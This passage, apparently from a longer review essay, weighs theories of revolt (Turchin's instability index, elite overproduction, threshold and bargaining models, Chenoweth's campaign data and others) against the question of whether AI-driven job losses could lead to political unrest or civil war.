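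Turchin's index can fall even when AI lowers workers' relative wage. Suppose output per head is $80,000 and a typical wage is $60,000, so the relative wage is 0.75. AI then raises output per head to $100,000 while wages stay the same, and the relative wage drops to 0.6. The mass component rises by 25%, but the same growth shrinks public debt relative to GDP by 20%, which exactly cancels the increase. In Turchin's equations, whatever does not go to workers goes to elites, so each member of the elite is also better off and the elite component falls by about 11%. The index as a whole therefore falls by about 11%.

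The equations do predict trouble later, as cheap labour allows more people to get rich and compete for the same positions. The delay depends on a parameter that sets the speed of upward mobility. Turchin uses 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, with little explanation. Distrust would probably rise too, which could reverse the result. Still, the claim that the index predicts an AI crisis requires assumptions that are not in the equations.

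### From displaced lawyers to civil war

Turchin's argument about AI is mostly verbal. It starts from social power, meaning a group's ability to defend its interests. When tractors and cars replaced horses, the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, and the horses could do nothing about it. Men without degrees did better, but they also had little power. As industrial jobs disappeared and unions declined, they lacked leaders who could organise them, and many turned to populist politicians such as Donald Trump.

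Turchin argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. He worries most about law graduates, and notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and about 4 by 2010. Starting salaries have split into two clusters, with roughly a quarter of new lawyers earning around $190,000 and half around $60,000, while many have $160,000 or more in student debt. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Turchin expects this to turn many of those who lose out into recruits for radical groups within about a decade.

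That list is weaker evidence than it seems, since lawyers are also common among conventional politicians. A poor job market also didn't make these men revolutionaries. Robespierre had a respectable practice in Arras, and before Lenin studied law, his elder brother was hanged for plotting to kill the tsar. Automating 44% of the tasks would also not eliminate 44% of lawyers' jobs. If legal advice became much cheaper, people might buy more of it, although they might buy it from AI services instead of lawyers.

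In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), RAND researcher Timothy Heath extends the argument to civil war. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can match or exceed people at intellectual work in general. In Heath's account, it first makes large numbers of lawyers, analysts, programmers and financial workers redundant, and creates too few good jobs to replace those it destroys. These professionals then turn against the leaders who backed the technology and ally with workers whose living standards have stagnated for decades. The state's attempt to suppress the movement sets off a civil war or revolution.

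Heath thinks democracies could be especially vulnerable, because they are less willing than dictatorships to purge or jail surplus elites. The remedies all have drawbacks. Guaranteeing everyone housing and health care would be expensive, and the rich have usually blocked the necessary taxes. China has tried to steer young people away from universities, but parents have fiercely resisted. Giving frustrated graduates government jobs would encourage more people to seek them, and could make control of the state worth fighting for.

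Each step in this sequence could fail. Displaced professionals might retrain, retire early or emigrate. Stachowiak and Pasek note that Poland had an unusually large number of people in their twenties around 2006 without any revolt, probably because so many left after the country joined the European Union. Emigration would help less if AI were replacing the same professions everywhere. The alliance with workers is also doubtful. Heath himself remarks that people who lost factory jobs may enjoy seeing the educated suffer in turn, and it is not obvious why they would risk their lives for displaced professionals.

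The last step is the hardest because counter-elites need soldiers to join them, or at least refuse to shoot. Laid-off analysts may be knowledgeable and write well, but they do not command troops. The splits that brought down Yanukovych were among people who still held power. Mass unemployment among junior professionals would cause such a split only if senior people took up their cause.

### The figure of 75%

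Heath supports the argument with a statistic attributed to Turchin and Goldstone, that about 75% of past cases in which societies had impoverished masses and surplus elites ended in political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. Heath probably found it in Goldstone's review, which opens with very similar wording and reports that the pattern led to "some form of convulsive state breakdown" in 75% of past cases. Goldstone took the number from Turchin's book *End Times* (2023), which makes the slightly different claim that 75% of *crises* ended in revolutions, civil wars or both (p. 224).

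A society can be under pressure without being in crisis. Suppose that 200 societies were under pressure because they had poor workers and too many elites, that half of them avoided a crisis, and that 75 of the other 100 had a revolution or civil war. Then 75% of the societies in crisis had a revolution or civil war, but only 37.5% of the societies under pressure did. Estimating the danger from AI requires the second percentage, but nobody has counted the societies that were under pressure and avoided a crisis.

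The cases come from CrisisDB, a database that Turchin and colleagues compiled. According to a review on the website Human Journey, the book drew on roughly 100 of 300 cases. Goldstone describes them as countries that had entered the crisis phase of the index's pattern, which would make Heath's reading more reasonable. But researchers cannot calculate the index for many of them. For example, the first 100 cases in the records of Seshat, the historical databank that hosts CrisisDB, include the abandonment of Cahokia, a Native American city near present-day St Louis, between 1200 and 1250. Researchers do not know what labourers earned there or how many people sought to become chief.

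A later analysis makes the fixed percentage look even less useful. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), which Turchin co-wrote, examines 168 cases and concludes that the consequences of a crisis are "largely unpredictable" and that there is no typical crisis. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), historians suggested the cases, so the sample favours episodes that were dramatic enough to remember. Jehn's summary of the results, *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis*, reports that about half the crises involved some kind of civil war and only about 5% ended in collapse. The civil war figure is consistent with the 75%, because some crises had revolutions without civil wars, but "collapse" is the wrong word for most of them. The median crisis lasted 22 years, far longer than the sudden breakdown that Heath imagines.

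Turchin has also argued, in an essay that Goldstone discusses, that societies have become more resilient as their institutions have grown more complex. If so, a rate calculated mostly from older societies would overstate the danger to the United States today. Goldstone disagrees and points to Germany in 1934, Chile in 1973, Iran in 1979, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Ukraine in 2014. These examples show that modern states can break down or turn authoritarian, but they mix coups, takeovers and revolutions, and a list of failures cannot show how often modern states fail.

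### Who belongs to the elite?

Mounk's more fundamental complaint is that Turchin's theory only seems to work because the meaning of "elite" changes. Broadly, it means anyone with a high income or even just a degree, but it can also mean only the few people who hold positions that are scarce by nature, such as seats in Congress or famous professorships. Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, made a similar criticism in a *New York Times* review of *End Times*. He argued that Turchin can find elite overproduction in so many periods because he defines the elite sometimes as the top 1%, sometimes as the top 10% and sometimes as every professional with a degree.

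Mounk accepts that the broad version has been true elsewhere. In South Korea, literacy rose from 22% in 1945 to 88% in 1970, while the economy was still mostly farming and manufacturing. In 1960 the law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and that April student protests brought down President Syngman Rhee. But American graduates around 2024 were in a very different position. Median household income was $80,610 overall, $117,600 for people with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for those with a professional degree. Only about 5% of recent graduates were unemployed.

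Heath is gloomier, saying that more than half of graduates are still underemployed (in jobs that do not require a degree) ten years after leaving university. Mounk replies that such figures are not new. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that graduates were no more likely to be underemployed than three decades earlier. A problem that has stayed the same for thirty years cannot explain why politics has become more turbulent.

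On the narrow version, Mounk agrees that far more people want to be novelists or history professors than ever succeed. But he argues that this was also true in the 1970s, and that most of those who fail can find decent work, for example as advertising executives or university administrators. Disappointed academics may have filled the ranks of Occupy Wall Street, but Mounk thinks the larger political change came from working-class voters who had never expected to join the elite.

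Turchin has a partial defence, since he designed his formula to combine competition for money with competition for government jobs. However, the formula uses the same count of elites for both, and *End Times* describes the problem as an overproduction of "young graduates with advanced degrees", a different group from the millionaires in the 2013 paper. Mounk and Fukuyama are right that a theory needs to settle on one group before anyone can test it.

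Goldstone defines elite overproduction more clearly in an interview with Gultasli, *Professor Goldstone*. It begins when more people feel entitled to elite positions while the number of those positions stagnates or falls. More graduates are harmless, even useful, as long as the number of elite positions keeps growing. The sign of overproduction is a sharp drop in social mobility. Goldstone says that at least 85% of Americans born in the 1940s and 1950s earned more in their twenties than their parents had, compared with under half of those born in the 1990s and early 2000s.

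The definition is an improvement, but the evidence does not match it. Earning more than one's parents has little to do with entering the elite, since a cleaner who earns more than her parents did as cleaners counts as a success. The decline is good evidence that many people's hopes have gone unmet, which could matter for the reasons Davies and Gurr gave, but it is much weaker evidence of a struggle for elite positions.

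The argument has become prominent in France, where commentators used Turchin's work to explain violence in Paris in October 2026. According to *Work on Political Instability*, an archive on Turchin's website, *Le Monde* reported sociologists' objections that month, and Turchin used the article to oppose restricting access to university. This fits Goldstone's definition, in which the trouble comes as much from a lack of good positions as from an excess of graduates.

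### Could AI create the missing surplus?

Mounk's crucial claim is that people who miss out on their preferred career can get another good job. He bases this on the American economy as it was around 2024, and AI could undermine the claim. So far, whenever one profession has shrunk, others have had vacancies. A lawyer who could not find legal work could go into consulting, marketing or administration. But language models can do part of the work in all of those fields, and Goldman already finds AI job losses in marketing. If the alternatives shrank along with the original careers, American graduates would start to resemble the Korean law graduates of 1960.

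The data do not yet show elite overproduction. In the Stanford payroll study, the occupations most exposed to AI were still adding jobs overall. By Goldstone's standard, that would be overproduction only if the number of people expecting such jobs were rising faster. The case is stronger for the youngest workers, whose employment in exposed occupations has shrunk, though it is unclear how much of that is due to AI.

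American universities award about 2 million bachelor's degrees a year. In the fast-displacement scenario, if half of the 15 million jobs in Goldman's estimate were professional and disappeared within three years, the loss would equal almost four years of new graduates. Mounk's description of a country where nearly every graduate can find decent work would then be out of date. In the slow scenario, students could see the change coming and choose other careers, although those who did not would add to a surplus that builds over decades.

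A surplus of graduates still need not produce a revolution. AI would create more aspirants to political power without creating more positions for them, since Congress has 535 voting members no matter how many lawyers lose their jobs. But in a democracy, most of them can run for office. According to an essay listed in *Work on Political Instability*, Turchin credited Zohran Mamdani's victory in the 2025 election for mayor of New York largely to graduates who earn barely enough to get by. If that is correct, frustrated graduates in the country's largest city organised against the establishment and elected a new mayor without a revolution.

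Much would therefore depend on the state, whose finances AI could weaken or strengthen. Suppose a government collects 30% of wages and 20% of profits, and national income is 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits. It receives 26. If AI shifts 10 from wages to profits, revenue falls to 25, just as more people need help. But if AI also makes the economy 4% larger, revenue returns to 26. A government that gained revenue could support displaced workers and keep paying its soldiers and officials, whereas one that could not tax the owners of AI would face the same kind of obstruction as the French crown in 1788.

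These theories would look wrong about AI if large numbers of professionals permanently lost their careers and public finances deteriorated, but the people in charge of the army, the courts and the legislature showed no more sign of dividing than before. It would also count against them if a solvent government with a united elite fell to a mass movement of the unemployed. Protests by laid-off programmers would not be evidence either way, since every theory of unrest allows for them.

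## The view that organisation and opportunity matter more than grievance

Since the 1970s, some sociologists and political scientists have argued that grievances are too common to explain when people revolt. In their view, revolts are rare because angry people can seldom act together, and even those who can must wait until the government is vulnerable. If this is right, the number of people who lose work to AI matters less than how well they can organise.

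### Resources and openings

The American sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald made a strong version of this argument in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). A protest movement needs money, staff, meeting places and volunteers with free time, and it competes for them much as firms compete for customers. Some supporters gain nothing themselves, like the white northerners who donated to the civil rights movement. McCarthy and Zald even suggested that a capable organisation can create the grievance it campaigns about.

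Charles Tilly, who with David Snyder had found no link between hardship and violence in French history, paid more attention to the ties between people. In *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), he argued that a group is well organised when its members share an identity and also know each other. Miners in a pit village, who share a trade and drink in the same pubs, are better organised in this sense than left-handed people, who have something in common but have mostly never met. Even a well-organised group needs an opportunity to act, which depends on how harshly the government would respond and whether anyone powerful would help.

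Doug McAdam used opportunity to explain the timing of the American civil rights movement in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982). Black southerners had been severely oppressed for generations, so oppression alone cannot explain why the movement grew rapidly in the 1950s. By then cotton had declined, which weakened the planters who relied on cheap Black labour, and millions of Black people had moved north, where they could vote. Black churches and colleges in southern cities had also grown. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the buses for over a year from December 1955, churches raised money and helped run the car pools that took people to work.

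McAdam added that people must come to believe that protest could succeed. This brings perceptions back into the theory and makes "opportunity" harder to define. People won't act on an opening they don't notice, and they may protest because they wrongly think they see one.

### Why similar crowds behave differently

Protesting is usually safer in a large crowd, so people watch what others do before they join. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) represents this with a threshold for each person, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join in.

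In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

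In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people. If it is 13, practically everyone ends up rioting, because a slightly wider spread puts more people at the low end to get things going. By the same arithmetic, an AI shock that made some people desperate and left the rest alone could cause a bigger protest than one that made everybody a little more willing to join.

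Real people are less consistent than Granovetter's model assumes. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave everyone some chance of joining before their threshold was met, or of holding back after it was. In one version, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has about a 45% chance of joining anyway, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's riot would soon close. They found that a little randomness made outcomes more predictable and tied them more closely to how strongly people wanted to act, and that this effect grew with the size of the group. Since revolutions involve far more than 100 people, this partly restores grievance as an explanation. But both papers study imaginary crowds, and real people's thresholds are unknown.

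### Hidden opposition

Under a dictatorship, people also hide what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) called this preference falsification. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending.

Suppose an official would suffer 10 units of harm from openly opposing the government, through lost promotions and trouble with the police, and 4 from pretending to support it, through lost self-respect. The official keeps quiet. If protests grow until open opposition would bring only 3 units of harm, the official joins them without having changed any opinion. The opposition then looks a little stronger, which reduces the harm somebody else would expect from joining. When the shah of Iran seemed to be losing in 1978, many of his supporters changed sides, but those who really preferred him held out longest, because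 pretending to oppose him would have hurt their self-respect most. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran gave the same explanation for the sudden collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. This mechanism also makes such revolutions very hard to foresee.

The pressure to hide opposition should be weaker in democracies, where people can vote against the government in secret without risk. The theory may fit workplaces better. An employee who fears being replaced has a reason to praise the company's AI tools in front of the boss, whatever they say at home. If many employees do this, a strike or a vote to unionise could surprise managers, though either would be far less serious than the fall of a government.

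### Weak states and civil war

The best-known statistical case against grievance concerns civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) studied 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 and counted 127 civil wars. They reasoned that if grievances caused these wars, there should be fewer in democracies and in countries that respect civil liberties, and more where the state discriminates against minority languages or religions, or where incomes are very unequal. Among countries with similar average incomes, none of these measures predicted where a war would start, and neither did ethnic diversity.

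Poorer countries were more likely to have civil wars. A country at the tenth percentile of income had an 18% chance of one starting within a decade, compared with 11% at the median and 1% at the ninetieth percentile. The risk also rose with mountainous terrain, from 6.5% for a flat country to about 13% for one that was half mountainous. Large populations, recent independence, political instability and oil exports also raised the risk.

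Fearon and Laitin think these factors show where a small band of guerrillas can survive. Rebel forces often have only a few hundred or a few thousand fighters, so a competent government could destroy them if it knew who and where they were. In their view, poor countries have more civil wars mainly because their police and armies are weak. Poverty also makes it easier to recruit fighters, and Fearon and Laitin acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two explanations.

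The results on grievance are less conclusive than they appear. The data on inequality were poor and covered only 108 countries, so Fearon and Laitin claim only that inequality has no *powerful* relationship with civil war. Laws and income statistics are also crude measures of how angry people are. And a cause can be necessary but too common to predict where war will break out. Fires need oxygen, for example, but a fire brigade cannot use oxygen to predict which building will burn next, because nearly every building contains it. If AI produced much more anger than governments faced between 1945 and 1999, these data could not rule out an effect.

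This view still suggests that civil war is unlikely in rich countries. Laid-off programmers in Seattle who rebelled would face a well-funded state and have nowhere to hide. Fearon and Laitin note that cities suit guerrillas badly because neighbours can inform on them anonymously. The danger would be greater if AI took business away from call centres and outsourced office work in a poorer country that pays its police partly from taxes on those industries.

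### The return to the city

Guerrilla war has become a less typical way to challenge a government. In *The Revolutionary City* (2022), the political scientist Mark Beissinger describes how revolutionaries moved to the countryside in the twentieth century to escape repression and recruit peasants, then returned to the cities near the century's end. The book's data cover 345 attempts between 1900 and 2014 to force out a government through mass pressure. In the newer kind of revolution, which Beissinger calls urban civic, huge crowds fill the centre of a capital and demand an end to corrupt or abusive rule, relying on numbers instead of weapons. Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 is a typical example.

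Protesters in the capital can bring the government to a halt within days, but they are also within easy reach of its police. They have to gather a large crowd quickly, which usually means uniting people who agree on little except that the leader must go. Such a crowd has no shared plan for the land, the banks or the factories. This helps to explain Beissinger's claim in Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022) that revolutions have become more frequent and less violent, but also change less.

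The causes of revolution have also changed. According to a review in International Policy Digest, inequality, poverty and underdevelopment are associated with social revolutions, which remake the class structure, but not with urban civic ones. This suggests that mass unemployment from AI would not be enough to bring mass protests to city squares. People would also need to see the government as corrupt or illegitimate, for example because ministers had taken money from AI companies while refusing to help the people those companies displaced.

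### How often peaceful campaigns win

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied 565 campaigns to remove a national leadership or win independence that began and ended between 1900 and 2019. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, meaning they achieved their aim within a year of their peak, compared with 26% of the violent ones (*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, 2020). Chenoweth attributes the difference to peaceful movements attracting more people from more parts of society, including relatives and friends of the soldiers who may have to decide whether to shoot.

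In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but since 2010 fewer than 34% have, along with 8% of violent ones. Beissinger has said that revolutions succeed more often than they used to, but that data set ends in 2014. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. This does not necessarily contradict the 34% figure, because it covers only movements for democracy and may use a stricter test of success.

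Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they re-examined the 2011 book in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan first made that comparison, and concluded that it misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. Even if they are right, the drop in success since the 1990s is a separate finding.

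Young people matter here because the employment gap in the Stanford payroll study falls on workers in their early twenties. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) looked at 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020, of which 46% succeeded. The success rate was 56% where young people made up more than half of the front line, 32% where their participation was moderate and 40% where it was limited, so success did not rise steadily with youth participation. Young people may simply turn out in greater numbers when a campaign already looks likely to win. Chenoweth and Cebul also cite research that found no improvement in youth unemployment after youth-led protests.

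### Factory workers and office workers

Organised labour was strongest in large factories. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied several General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days. They were a small part of the company's workforce, but other plants needed the parts made in Flint, so most of the company's production stopped. General Motors then recognised their union. The strikers worked in the same buildings, had a union to lead them and could stop the assembly lines.

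Displaced office workers would have much less of this. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth now and only about 6% in private companies. Many office workers work from home. So far the losses have come mostly through reduced hiring, and graduates who are never hired have no colleagues. People without work also tend to withdraw. When the textile mill closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, researchers who lived there found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books despite their free time, and gradually left political clubs.

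Lack of leverage would be harder to fix than lack of contact. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Once AI can do their work, they have nothing to withhold, so office workers would have to act before the technology was good enough to replace them. Hollywood's screenwriters did so in 2023, when they had a strong union and the studios still needed them. After a 148-day strike, they won limits on the use of AI. But workers who expect to be replaced may be afraid to go first. Granovetter similarly expected that teachers without tenure would need to see more colleagues on strike before they joined.

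The power to stop production would shift to workers AI cannot yet replace, such as electricians, lorry drivers and the technicians who keep data centres running. Chenoweth describes how a strike by hospital workers in Hong Kong in February 2020 led the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints. A movement of displaced professionals would be far more dangerous to a government if workers like these joined it, but their wages might be rising, which could give them less reason to join.

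Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that highly skilled workers "may be better positioned to organise" than those whom earlier machines displaced. They do have more of the resources that McCarthy and Zald thought movements need, including savings, education and useful contacts. Lawyers and doctors also have professional associations that politicians listen to. But these advantages also make it easier for them to get what they want without a revolution. A bar association, for example, has little reason to support one if it can persuade legislators to reserve court work for human lawyers.

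### Cheaper organising

AI might make up for some of these weaknesses by making movements easier to run. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarises a workshop where activists and researchers discussed this. Participants thought AI could help organisers analyse information, draft texts and manage outreach, but agreed that it could not replace personal relationships. They also noted that authoritarian governments and large corporations had adopted AI first, in some cases for surveillance. The report records what experienced people expect and does not measure whether AI has strengthened any movement.

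The record since 2012 does not support the assumption that information is the only obstacle to revolution and that each improvement in communication therefore makes governments easier to overthrow. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) identified this assumption behind popular accounts of social media and the Arab Spring. Chenoweth counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade, but average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. For a country the size of the United States, that is a fall from about 9 million people to 4.5 million.

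Chenoweth thinks digital organising is part of the reason. It can bring a crowd together within days, but the crowd often has no organisation that can plan a strike, restrain violent members or negotiate. In Nepal in 2025, rioters quickly overtook a peaceful march, and the next day a crowd burned down the parliament building. The government fell, and young activists used the chat platform Discord to choose an interim one. A loosely organised movement can therefore still win, though whether it can keep its gains is less certain.

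If AI continues this trend, it would lead to more protests without making each one more likely to succeed. It could also make online support less convincing. In a threshold model, people decide whether to join based on how many others they believe have joined. Once anyone can generate a million realistic fake supporters, people will learn little from a wave of angry posts about how many of their neighbours would turn up, and they may rely more on the crowds they see in the street.

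### Grievances that create organisations

Grievance and organisation are less separate than these theories imply, because people who suffer the same harm at the same time often organise in response. The sociologist Edward Walsh found that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, new protest groups formed in nearby communities and existing ones grew rapidly. In Poland, a rise in meat prices in 1980 set off strikes that led to Solidarity, which had close to 10 million members within about a year. Resources still mattered in both places, since the Pennsylvanians lived near each other and the Polish strikers worked together in shipyards and factories where some had gone on strike before.

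The protests that Chenoweth and Cebul describe had less to build on. Youth unemployment was about 20% in Nepal and 35% in Morocco, but it had been high for years. In Nepal, anger at corruption brought people out to protest after pictures of politicians' children showing off luxury goods spread online. The pictures turned a general complaint into one about named people. Job losses from AI could also lead to protests if people blamed them on particular companies or politicians.

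Data centres may provide a target of this kind. They use a great deal of electricity and water and, unlike a language model, have a physical location. Climate Advocacy Lab's *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (2026) urges climate groups to join local campaigns against them, which it sees as a "huge opportunity for cross-class, multiracial organizing". The Lab wants these campaigns to grow, so this is more a hope than a finding. But a homeowner worried about electricity bills and a programmer who has lost a job could get to know each other at a public hearing. At least at first, they would be asking the council to refuse a building permit.

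## The view that revolt is a matter of incentives and bargaining

Granovetter and Kuran treated joining a revolt as a decision that depends on what others are doing. Economists' models of the same decision leave out much of what makes people rebel, including anger, but they specify how an economic shock would change what each person stands to gain or lose.

### Wages and prizes

The opportunity cost of fighting is what a person gives up to fight, chiefly wages. It suggests that revolts should be more common in bad times, when work pays poorly. The prize effect, which economists also call rapacity, suggests that revolts should be more common when there is more wealth to gain by seizing the state or a resource. A boom often raises both wages and the prize, so it could make fighting either more or less attractive.

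Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2011) argued in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* that the result depends on which industry is booming. Their model has one industry that relies mostly on capital, such as oil, and another that relies mostly on labour, such as coffee growing. People can work in either industry or live by taking what others produce. This last group ranges from car-stereo thieves to guerrillas who tax a territory.

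When the price of oil rises, the oil industry expands and coffee growing shrinks. The coffee farms release more workers than the oil industry can absorb at the old wage, so wages fall while the returns to capital rise. People then give up less in wages by fighting and can gain more from it. A rise in the price of coffee has the opposite effect, because coffee growers need many more workers and have to raise wages to get them.

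In the model, people move between work and fighting until both pay the same, which gives

A(F) = F / ((r/w)K + L)

Here F is the number of fighters, A(F) is the share of output they take, K is the amount of capital, L is the number of people, r is the return on a unit of capital and w is the wage. A price change can alter only r/w in this equation, so a shock increases fighting if it raises the return on capital relative to wages.

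One of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's numerical examples has 100 people and 100 units of capital, and F fighters take a share F/(150 + F) of output. When a unit of capital earns 60% of a worker's wage, 10 people fight. A 10% rise in the price of the capital-intensive good raises that percentage to about 80% and the number of fighters to 30. If the price of the labour-intensive good then also rises by 10%, the number of fighters falls back to 10. Evidence on commodity prices is broadly consistent with this. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin's *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2020) found that higher prices for farm goods reduce conflict, while higher oil prices increase it.

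Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect as a higher price, even if it is not designed to save labour. In another example, a 5% improvement makes the economy richer, but larger ones provoke so much fighting that total output falls. AI seems to be a capital-intensive industry, because a data centre costs billions of dollars and employs few people once it is running.

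However, the result holds only if fighting is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. Guerrillas with rifles meet that condition, but an armed group that relied on autonomous drones might not. The model also does not distinguish theft from rebellion, so in a rich country with a strong police force its prediction might mean more fraud and burglary rather than civil war. AI is also harder to loot than diamonds, which rebels can dig up and sell, because they could not run a captured data centre for long without electricity, engineers and replacement chips. The main way to capture the wealth from AI would be to control the government and tax the owners.

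The model also implies that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would not reduce fighting, because fighters would receive it too. A wage subsidy would, because people lose it when they stop working. But the model assumes that people care only about their average income. In reality, someone with a secure income has more to lose by going to prison, and a government could stop paying convicted rebels. A wage subsidy would also do little for people whom nobody would hire at any wage.

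### When revolution pays

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) applies similar reasoning to whole classes. In their theory, a rich elite governs a poor majority who cannot vote but can threaten revolution. The threat is greatest when people have little to lose, as in a recession.

Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ the share that a revolution would permanently destroy. A revolution in this model always succeeds, and the poor divide whatever is left equally. If national income is Y and there are N poor people, each of them now receives

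(1 − θ)Y / N

and after a revolution would receive

(1 − μ)Y / N

The second amount is larger when θ > μ, so the poor prefer revolution if the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolution would destroy. Acemoglu calls this condition the revolution constraint, because it limits how much the elite can safely keep. In the invented examples below, AI first raises the rich's share of income, and then automated repression raises the cost of revolt.

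| Situation | National income | Share of the rich (θ) | Share destroyed (μ) | Poor's income now | Poor's income after revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40% | 50% | 60 | 50 |
| AI shifts income to the rich | 100 | 55% | 50% | 45 | 50 |
| The same shift in a larger economy | 200 | 55% | 50% | 90 | 100 |
| The same shift with automated repression | 100 | 55% | 65% | 45 | 35 |

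In the third row the poor are 50% richer than they were before AI, but they would be better off still if they revolted. Theories of relative deprivation could also predict a revolt, because people might feel entitled to more. In the bargaining view resentment plays no part, and the poor revolt because they have more to gain by taking over. In the last row the poor are as badly off as in the second, but they don't revolt because a revolution would leave them even worse off.

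AI could also make revolution more destructive, even without repression. Peasants who seized an estate in 1789 could plough it the next spring. An economy that depended on a few chip factories and specialists would be much easier to wreck, which would discourage people from trying to seize it.

The assumption that the poor share the gains equally leaves out a problem that the economist Gordon Tullock called the paradox of revolution. If there are 10 million poor people, one more person in the street barely changes the chance of success. Those who stay at home get the same share afterwards without risking being shot, so each person would do better to stay at home and hope that others go. The condition θ > μ therefore shows when a revolution would benefit the poor as a group, but whether they can act on it depends on how well they can organise. In practice, the leaders of a revolution may also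 keep much of the wealth for themselves.

### Why a promise may not be enough

If people would gain from a revolution, the rich could try to prevent it by paying them. In the second row of the table, 5 a year would make up the difference. But people can organise a revolution only in unusual years, and once the crowds have gone home, the rich have no reason to keep paying. The rich would gain from making a binding promise to continue, but they have no way to make one. This is known as the commitment problem.

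Suppose that the poor can organise a revolution in one year out of four, and that they value next year's income 5% less than this year's. The rich pay only in years when they are under threat. If we count from one of those years and give later years less weight, years of threat make up about 29% of the future. For the payments to be worth 5 a year, each would have to be about 17. If taxes can move at most 8 a year from rich to poor, no promise of occasional payments will prevent a revolution, although 8 every year would be more than enough.

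The vote solves this problem because it lasts. Once the poor majority can vote, it can set taxes in quiet years too. The rich would rather make payments than share power, so in the model they concede the vote only when the poor have good reason not to trust their promises. A constant threat of revolt can therefore make democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt every year, the rich could pay them 5 a year and stay in charge. Acemoglu also considers elites who keep some promises in quiet years because they fear what will happen the next time the poor can revolt. He finds that this makes more redistribution credible but does not remove the problem.

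The rich can also use force. In this example, giving up 8 every year costs them as much as repression that takes about half of their income in each threatened year. They would therefore concede the vote if repression took 60% of their income in those years, but would use repression if AI cut that to 10%. Greater inequality also makes repression more attractive to the rich, because poor voters would set higher taxes and democracy would cost the rich more. In the model, democracy therefore emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor do not threaten revolution when inequality is low and the rich choose repression when it is very high.

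Rich countries mostly have universal suffrage already, so their citizens can try to tax the gains from AI without a revolution. The danger there could come from the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistribution gives the rich a reason to back a coup, and that very unequal societies may switch back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. But the rich may not need a coup. In another model Acemoglu describes, landowners respond to democracy by spending more on informal power, such as lobbying, until they have as much control as before. They do this more effectively when there are fewer of them, because each keeps a larger share of the benefit. A few large AI companies could be well placed to do the same.

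### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

The best-known test of the theory comes from England, where at most 3% of the population could vote before 1832. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, a wave of arson and machine-breaking that spread across the south and east. The Whigs, who wanted a limited reform of Parliament, took office that November. Their reform bill passed the House of Commons by one vote in March 1831, and the government then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

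Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to support reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared these counts with the share of seats that the Whigs and their Radical allies won, allowing for earlier election results and local conditions such as employment and corruption.

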